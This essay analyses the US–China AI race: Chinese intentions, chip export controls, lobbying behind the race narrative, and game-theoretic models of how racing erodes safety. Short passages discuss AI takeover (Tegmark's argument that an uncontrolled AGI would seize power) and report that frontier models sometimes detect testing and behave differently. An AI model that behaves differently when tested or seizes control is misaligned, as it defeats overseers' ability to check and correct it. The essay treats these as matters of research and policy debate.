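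Xi's speeches to foreign audiences are weaker evidence, because a country that is behind has good reason to recommend sharing. In July 2026 he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". At a summit in Shenzhen that November, President Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) treats the contrast as a real difference in policy, which it may be.

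### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies openly state the goal that the AI+ plan leaves out. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said he wants to build AGI. More recently, jacquesthibs reports, Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea" that AI should improve itself. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem increasingly to expect AGI but not yet to take superintelligence seriously, though Wu's announcement is an obvious exception.

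Wu also had a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba rents out computing power, and such talk attracts customers, investors and engineers to Chinese companies as it does to American ones. Anyone who dismisses American executives' predictions as marketing should discount his too.

The models Chinese companies build are a better guide than the speeches. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. By August, according to Chatham House, it ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two from Anthropic. But Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*, an article on an investors' website, that a joint American and British assessment placed it well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. He also mentions accusations that Moonshot used restricted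 American chips in third countries and trained on the answers of American models. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

Kimi K3 shows that Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, wants to reach the frontier. But Moonshot let anyone download the model, including Americans, which it would be unlikely to do if the model were a weapon meant to secure a decisive advantage. The practice may not last. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models.

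In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin draws on 35 years in China's technology industry to argue that Washington mistakes rival companies for a single state project. Chinese developers compete with each other for survival and make money in different ways. Zhipu earns most of its revenue by installing AI on customers' premises, while MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. Graylin adds that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before they became famous in January 2025. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three leading American ones.

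American restraint alone is unlikely to halt Chinese AI development, because Moonshot has to keep up with Alibaba and DeepSeek whatever OpenAI does. But this competition is commercial, and a company can win it without gaining a decisive advantage over the United States.

The Chinese government could still use the companies' work for its own purposes. Graylin acknowledges that it can direct them when it believes critical interests are at stake, and that it recently pressed leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. It could also hold them back, since Zhipu's plan for a self-training model comes close to what Chatham House says Beijing wants to avoid.

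### What chips and money allow

China spends far less on AI than the United States. Chan told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Heffernan cites later Goldman Sachs projections of $764 billion for five American companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones, a ratio of about seven and a half to one. Some analysts expect Chinese spending to grow slightly faster, however.

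A country with fewer resources may still be trying to win, so this gap is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than critics of the race story often suggest. Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A company that can't buy a hundred thousand advanced chips will naturally emphasise efficiency, and might build American-style data centres if it could.

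The dispute over Nvidia's H200 chip is more revealing because it shows how Beijing responded when offered more computing power. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow sales to China, under certain conditions, of the H200, which is powerful but not Nvidia's best chip. Beijing then restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. When Graylin wrote in 2026, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that none had yet been sold.

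A government that expected AGI to decide the contest by 2028 would be unlikely to turn away the best chips it could legally buy. A government preparing for a longer contest might, if it feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. The episode is therefore good evidence against a Chinese sprint, but it doesn't show that China has no long-term ambition to lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that it is also evidence against an American one, since a government fully committed to a race would not have offered its rival the chips.

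Estimates of how far China is behind vary. Chan puts its best models several months or more behind the American ones, while Graylin puts the gap at two or three months. Heffernan cites an estimate of about six and a half months by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power would otherwise produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers cut it roughly in half through distillation, or training their models on American models' answers.

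If that estimate is roughly right, American progress speeds up Chinese progress even if it doesn't provoke China into racing, because Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of each new American one. A slowdown in the United States would then slow China down for a while, whatever Beijing wanted. But distillation doesn't explain all of China's progress, and Chan stresses that Chinese developers have also made genuine innovations. If they caught up, they would also have no stronger American models left to distill.

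### Who reacted to whom

China wanted its own chip industry before the United States tried to deny it chips. Its two largest chip manufacturers were founded in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to become a world leader in every major part of the industry by 2030. China's 2017 AI plan was also its own initiative, though events abroad influenced it. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, and the Obama White House had published reports on AI.

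American fears of an AI race date from China's 2017 AI plan, in which it said it would become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, considers the alarm excessive. The plan's target for the size of China's AI industry in 2030 was one trillion yuan, only a little above what market analysts were predicting when he wrote in 2024, and far below what anyone would expect from AGI. But the officials who set the target didn't know what language models would be able to do, so it is weak evidence of what China wants from AI today.

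The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactured its chips, and kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China the machines that print the finest circuits. The Biden administration imposed export controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials at first worried about misuse of AI in general, but increasingly worried that China would reach AGI first. On this account, the United States was acting on a theory about AGI that few people in Beijing seem to have shared at the time.

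Chan says that these controls shocked the Chinese government and put its existing chip programme "into high gear". China already wanted to make its own chips, but now it pursued that aim more urgently and tried to replace almost every foreign supplier at once. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and Chinese developers had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips. By 2025, Chinese chips made up 41% of the market. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, although Chinese factories still struggle to produce advanced chips in large numbers without ASML's best machines.

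Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the controls were at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 will accept a stronger Huawei in 2032, but those who don't expect it until the 2040s may conclude that the United States has given up its leverage for a few months' lead.

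DeepSeek succeeded as a private venture, which Liang founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, rather than as a government response to the controls. The controls hindered an ambition that was already there. Because of the chip shortage, DeepSeek's engineers had to get more out of fewer chips. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, the policy analyst Lindsay Gorman quoted the complaint of DeepSeek's chief executive: "Money has never been the problem for us." The problem, he said, was the ban on advanced chips.

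There is clearer evidence that American officials reacted to DeepSeek than that DeepSeek reacted to them. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which he said had hampered American companies with no regard for whether China would restrict its own. Xi addressed the Politburo on AI three months later, and DeepSeek's success may have encouraged him to do so more than any American threat did.

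In July 2025 the Trump administration published its plan for global dominance in AI. China's AI+ plan followed a month later, but Premier Li Qiang had announced the AI+ initiative in March 2024, so the initiative was not a response to the American plan. The American plan may still have influenced the debate within China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. Liu reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it illustrates how a spiral might work inside a government, by weakening the officials who favour caution.

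There was a clearer tit-for-tat over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In late September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports, though it had begun building the licensing system in April. After Trump and Xi met, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. The rare-earth dispute fits the first half of that prediction, but the suspension shows that both sides could stop escalating.

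American concessions on chips, by contrast, have not reversed China's reaction to the controls. After Washington offered the H200, China's 2026 five-year plan still called for "extraordinary measures" to break through them. People who distrust Beijing will say that it wanted independence all along, while those who blame Washington will say that no government would rely again on a supplier that had cut it off. Either way, an American president who relaxes the controls cannot expect the Chinese chip programme to slow in return.

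### Who promoted the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in his 2026 chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In his article with Loke, he says that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. He worries that the fiction could come true, because China may start racing if it is told often enough that it is in a race for survival.

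In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that the two countries are already racing to AGI, despite the rhetoric of company leaders. One reason they give, both there and in a later paper with Rendall, is that neither country has imposed anything like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who spread the story in the United States and what they wanted. It traces the story from 2017 onwards through congressional testimony, advertisements, company submissions to government, political donations and the careers of officials who moved between companies, research institutes and the White House. Liu's Transformer article summarises much of the study.

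They found that companies invoked China for different purposes. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

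OpenAI's 2025 comments on the administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and use it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar appeals to competition in the comments of Anthropic and Google. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) gives some independent support. It analyzes recurring themes in Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and identifies an "AI nationalism", the view that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

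But the companies wanted different policies. Anthropic has pressed for tighter chip controls on the grounds that China must not win. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that the controls are misguided and that America wins by selling its technology to the world. If both policies can be defended as ways to beat China, that goal probably doesn't explain why a company chooses one over the other. The companies' interests and their beliefs about AGI are more likely reasons.

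Following documents and careers shows who told the story and who benefited, but not how much difference the story made. American officials had other reasons to worry about China, such as its military growth and its claim to Taiwan, and might have imposed the controls without any lobbying. A study of American lobbying will also find mostly American speakers. To show that the story is almost entirely American, a researcher would have to search Chinese speeches and plans just as thoroughly, including the local programmes Johnson describes.

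Hashim and Liu also have connections to their subject. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu works for its publisher. The magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links to Anthropic. The article describes the funder as supporting research institutes that helped bring about the export controls. Transformer discloses the funding, and the article criticises the funder's allies, so the connection doesn't obviously bias the article towards its conclusions.

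Defenders of the race reply that a self-interested speaker can still be right. British arms manufacturers stood to gain from rearmament in the 1930s, but Germany was in fact rearming. We can't tell from Altman's wish for public money whether China had an AGI project in 2017. No evidence of one has emerged, which counts against his claim.

Self-interest is still a reason to check a claim, especially when the speaker knows more than the listener. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI companies to groups in earlier arms races that had privileged information and something to gain from exaggerating a foreign threat. Officials who can't judge for themselves how close AGI is have to rely partly on the companies that want to build it. The same caution applies to Nvidia when it says that chip controls backfire, and to Beijing when it presents itself as the champion of cooperation.

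### How to tell the difference

On the public evidence, Chinese companies would develop advanced AI whether or not the United States sought the lead. The Chinese state's chip programme also began before the American controls, though the controls made it faster and broader. There is no public evidence of a state project to reach superintelligence before the United States, although a secret one is possible.

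If China is still not racing to superintelligence after four years of chip controls and a declared American drive for dominance, those policies have not yet provoked the race that critics of lead-then-share strategies fear. Critics can reply that the policies will provoke one once Beijing believes in superintelligence, and the *Qiushi* article makes that reply more plausible than it was a year ago. Defenders of the strategy also have a problem, because a country already developing AI as fast as it could would have bought the H200s.

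The clearest sign of a change would be Beijing taking computing power away from competing companies and pooling it in one project. This would support the critics if it came soon after the United States set up a national project of the kind Aschenbrenner proposes, and Chinese officials cited the American project as their reason in internal documents. It would support the defenders if it came while the United States was holding back. Other signs would be an end to free downloads of the best Chinese models, or China suddenly becoming willing to import every chip that American law allows. Beijing's treatment of Zhipu would also be informative, since a government determined to win would encourage a self-training model, while one mainly concerned with control would restrain it.

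An American slowdown would be the most direct test of whether China would race anyway, but the early results could be misleading. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they might slow down at first because they had less to learn from. They might also seem to speed up while they closed the remaining gap. Until they had caught up, their behaviour would not show whether they were willing to hold back too.

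## How racing wears down caution

A race that never leads to war could still end badly if it makes developers careless. This argument usually starts with a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended. A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions, which raises the risk of disaster.

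A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### A longer lead and a less careful leader

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to cut its precautions as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that the leader can afford

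*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as accepting defeat (0.4 × 0.5). With the leader's safety at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

Suppose the leader makes a bid for dominance that raises its lead to 0.3 but also raises enmity to 1. To stay ahead, it must then lower its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The leader has to hurry more than before, despite its longer lead, because the follower now considers losing as bad as disaster and would abandon every precaution to avoid it.

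In this model, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Defenders of a lead-then-share strategy can point out that, by the same formula, if a credible offer to share had kept enmity at 0.5, the lead of 0.3 would have allowed a safety level of 0.6. But the enmity in this calculation is the follower's, so it depends on how Beijing expects to fare after an American victory, not on how much Americans trust their own intentions.

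### Teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking. When μ is 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
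| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures illustrate the main findings but are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure μ or *e* for real companies or countries. Greater enmity raises the risk wherever the teams are taking risks at all. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

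In this model, information tends to make the race more dangerous. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, whereas a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, must choose a middling level of safety. The least informed race is always the safest. But when enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

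This is only a limited argument against the United States and China monitoring each other's AI projects, because the teams in the model choose their safety levels once and cannot offer restraint in return for a rival's restraint. Governments want the information mainly so that they can make that exchange.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that teams cannot change their capability, which is what a lead-then-share strategy aims to do. The two-team example assumed that a bid for dominance would lengthen the lead. If the follower instead invested more and kept the gap at 0.2 while enmity rose to 1, safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would be 80%. The model can be used to calculate that outcome, but not how likely this scenario is.

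The model also leaves out safety research. In it, precautions only slow a team down, and no team can discover a way to be safe that slows it down less. *Racing to the Precipice* itself lists other simplifications. For example, it assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that teams go straight to their final level of precaution. In reality, each side might cut its precautions a little at a time in response to the other.

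Later economists have filled some of these gaps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This result agrees with the earlier finding about the number of teams.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. When the more advanced company's AI passes the threshold, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race if this risk is low and pace themselves, without any government telling them to, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, as in a trust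 dilemma.

A simple case shows how much risk profit-seeking companies might accept. Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both paced themselves to keep to the safety threshold. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, pacing is more profitable for both only when that risk exceeds 5% a year. At 4% a year, they would make more money by racing, though the chance of getting through 20 years without a disaster would be about 45%. These companies count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

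Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so pacing is harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. Information seems to be dangerous when rivals can only compete, but useful when each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

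Little direct evidence shows how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

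Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was statistically fragile. Both patterns need to be tested again because the researchers found them only after their original predictions had failed. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas losing control of AI would harm others too. If countries also take more risks when they are behind, a long American lead might make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less so.

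### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark set out his suicide-race argument in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay. In an ordinary arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He argues in four steps that the contest for AGI can have no such winner:

1. If the West pursues an entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
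3. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend) or control it in some other way.
4. An AGI that nobody controls will take power from the country that built it as well as from its rivals.

Tegmark's conclusion depends on the third step, which implies that even a country with no rivals would lose by building AGI too early. If that step is false, the contest is an ordinary arms race and the winner may gain a great deal. The first two steps explain why the racers wouldn't stop to solve the problem. Tegmark overstates the first, since four years of chip controls have not yet led China to start a state project to build superintelligence, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that step.

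He gives several reasons for the third step. He thinks companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. AI companies also spend much less on control than on capability, and members of their safety teams have resigned in protest.

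These are good reasons for worry, but they don't establish that control will come too late, and expert opinion is divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a review from that year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They add newer evidence that the best models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently when they do. This makes it harder to check whether a model is aligned, but it doesn't show that researchers can't solve the problem.

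Tegmark challenged his critics to publish a plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. He would not believe a company that said it had a secret plan, because the company would have a reason to share it. If it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner could control its AGI. A reader proposed in the comments training AI on large synthetic datasets that illustrate human values. Tegmark replied that this plan included no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk, which regulators demand for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors. The reader thought that several imperfect safeguards together could be enough.

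If Tegmark is right, leaders who fully accepted his third step would have no reason to race, just as Fudenberg and Koh's companies don't race when the risk is high. A suicide race would therefore happen only if leaders doubted the danger or feared defeat even more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, these officials would have an enmity close to 1, or even above 1, which the model excludes.

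### Where the safety work goes

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more modest claim in *Against racing to AGI*. Their argument requires only that racing makes control harder to achieve, not that control is impossible.

The simplest way racing wears down caution is by leaving less time for safety work. If a race doubles the speed of development, a safety team that would have had a year to study and use each generation of models before the next one replaced it gets six months. The team would need twice as many researchers, human or artificial, to do the same work.

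A race also makes those researchers harder to find, because companies want their best people and most of their computing power for building the next model. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. This is only one company, and its main competitors were American, so the episode is better evidence of commercial pressure than of pressure to compete with China.

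Racing also encourages secrecy. A company or government that fears copying will publish less, so the public will know less about the risks others are taking on its behalf. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. Some cooperation might still be possible. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want the Soviets to lose control of theirs.

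The least obvious harm from racing is that it makes safety testing less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable AI stays below the level the developer knows how to handle. Testing shows when the AI is about to pass that level, but the warning is useful only if the developer can then stop. The same is true of audits for hidden goals and of methods for supervising AI at work. Pressure to keep going therefore makes much existing safety research less valuable, even if nobody cuts its budget.

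A government can require all the companies in its country to stop at the same point, which removes much of the pressure, but no government can do this for the whole world. Rendall and colleagues also worry that the least careful developer will set the standard for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

These dangers alone do not remove the incentive to race in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own example. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. To allow for the dangers, they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice for each country, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races.

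To change that, the paper has to lower the value of racing alone to 3, on the grounds that a small lead may not bring a decisive advantage and that rivals could steal or sabotage the leader's work. It then raises the value of mutual restraint to 5 to include the benefits of cooperation, which turns the game into a trust dilemma. People who doubt those two changes can accept all the paper's claims about safety and still want to race.

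### Does national rivalry shorten timelines?

American companies would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry, so they may cut corners on safety regardless of what the US government says about China. Critics who blame lead-then-share strategies for this haste need some evidence that rivalry between countries adds to it.

Funding patterns show little sign of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and that talented people still moved freely between companies and countries. The large American cloud companies were spending their own money. When President Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle were among the companies promising to invest up to $500 billion, and the government's role was mainly to help them build faster.

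Permits are better evidence that racing wears down caution. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. On the day it appeared, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The government cited a foreign rival as a reason to remove an obstacle to building. The time this saves depends on whether permits were the main cause of delay, since builders also wait for chips, turbines and grid connections.

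The evidence that racing weakens regulation is mixed, because the argument from rivalry has influenced the White House more than Congress or California. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters of the ban argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. California passed a safety law for frontier developers that September. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

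Safety oversight can also weaken for reasons unrelated to China. Early in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, targeted all federal employees in their probationary period. According to Rendall and colleagues, these employees included most of those working on AI, including AI safety.

National rivalry has so far done more to weaken restraints on AI development than to drive it, and its greatest effect may be on attempts to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of several competing American companies voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Companies that fear each other could accept a common limit enforced by Washington. But Amodei would slow down only as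 far as the lead over China allows, so fear of China constrains how strict that limit can be.

Rivalry between countries may also involve more enmity than rivalry between companies. An OpenAI engineer could live comfortably in a world where Google built a safe AGI first. A Chinese official would have more to fear from a coalition that had announced that it aimed for military superiority. In the Armstrong model, such enmity leads the front-runner to take fewer safety precautions, even if nobody's timeline changes.

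Chip controls slow China's AI development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this makes the world safer only if China would otherwise have been ahead, because the risk depends on the most capable AI, and slowing the follower leaves that AI unchanged. The model leaves out the possibility that a careless follower could cause a disaster with a weaker system.

### If alignment is tractable

People who think alignment is solvable object that slowing AI would also slow safety research. Methods tested on weak models may not work on strong ones, so researchers need strong models to study. They may also need strong models as research assistants. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align more powerful systems, and Google DeepMind also expects future AI to help people supervise AI. On this view, a race makes the alignment problem urgent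 sooner but also gives researchers the models they need to solve it sooner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models help researchers, but argue that a slower pace gives them longer to use each one. They also argue that alignment would remove only one of several dangers. A government with a perfectly obedient AGI could use it to dominate others, or its rivals could start a war to stop it. To keep up with each other, companies could hand over decisions to obedient AI systems one by one, until people no longer controlled the result. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and agreements between governments, which still take time even though AI can help people negotiate them.

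The formal models do not settle the dispute about alignment, because they assume that progress on safety does not depend on progress in AI, which is what the two sides disagree about. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same rate however fast AI develops. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, also takes the rate at which people learn to make AI safe as given. An optimist would say this rate depends on having better AI to work with.

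A small change to Fudenberg and Koh's model shows that the benefit of slowing down depends on how much safety research gains from advances in capability. Suppose capability grows at speed *v* and safety grows at *a* + *bv*, where *a* is the progress safety researchers would make anyway and *b* is how much safety improves with each unit of capability gained. The gap between capability and safety then widens at a rate of (1 − *b*)*v* − *a*. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the gap widens by 0.3 a year at full speed (*v* = 1) but by only 0.05 at half speed. If *b* is 1, the gap narrows by 0.2 a year at any speed, so slowing down makes no difference to it.

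The optimists therefore need *b* to be close to 1, and better models alone won't get it there. Developers would also have to put enough of each new model's labour into safety research, just when a close rival gives them the strongest reason to use it to build the next model.

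## Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

The strongest safety argument for seeking a lead is that a developer far ahead of its rivals would feel less pressure to use every new model to build the next one. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to get safety right. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave room for perhaps six extra months of alignment research, while a lead of one or two months would leave almost none.

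He would spend those months near the end, when AI can already do the work of AI researchers and is improving itself quickly. In *The Leopold Model*, a commentary on the essays, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out the unstated assumption behind this timing, that alignment research achieves far more when advanced AI can help with it.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview on Patel's podcast, Aschenbrenner explained why he would not simply agree with China to slow down. He said that the nuclear powers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because they kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more would gain little. In a close AI race, he said, each side might think a three-month lead was enough to win and would be strongly tempted to break the agreement.

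The plan works only if the leader has a real lead, knows it, and doesn't lose it to theft or imitation. The leader must notice the danger in time and then choose to slow down. Mowshowitz points out that the extra months must also make the difference between failure and success. If alignment is easy, the leader took the risks of racing unnecessarily, and if it is very hard, six months won't be enough.

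Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that six extra months would turn failure into success, and a 70% chance that each of the four other conditions holds. If the chances are independent, all four conditions hold about 24% of the time, and the lead prevents a disaster about 7% of the time. Seeking the lead is then worthwhile on safety grounds only if the race adds less than seven percentage points to the risk. The conditions probably aren't independent, since a government that guarded its AI companies well might also watch their models closely. If the four conditions always held or failed together, the lead would prevent a disaster 21% of the time.

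### How long the lead is

Estimates of the American lead are imprecise and mostly judgements, but none is close to a year. In September 2026 Kumari cited a report in Fortune that American companies were still months ahead. A commenter in *How did Leopold do*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, put the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen about three to six months behind the best. Graylin estimated the lead at two or three months, and the Institute for Progress at about six and a half. The United States is therefore nearer to the close race that Aschenbrenner feared than to the lead he wanted.

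If the United States paused for six months and China kept up its pace, the United States would finish three or four months behind by Graylin's estimate, or about two weeks ahead by the Institute for Progress's. With fewer new American models to learn from, China would probably slow down too, but nobody knows by how much. Mowshowitz observes that a leader won't use its lead unless it is confident of the margin.

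The gap also varies with the task. According to figures Kumari cites from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks, which are probably the ones that matter here because they include AI research. Comparisons of released models can also mislead, because companies on both sides may have better unreleased models.

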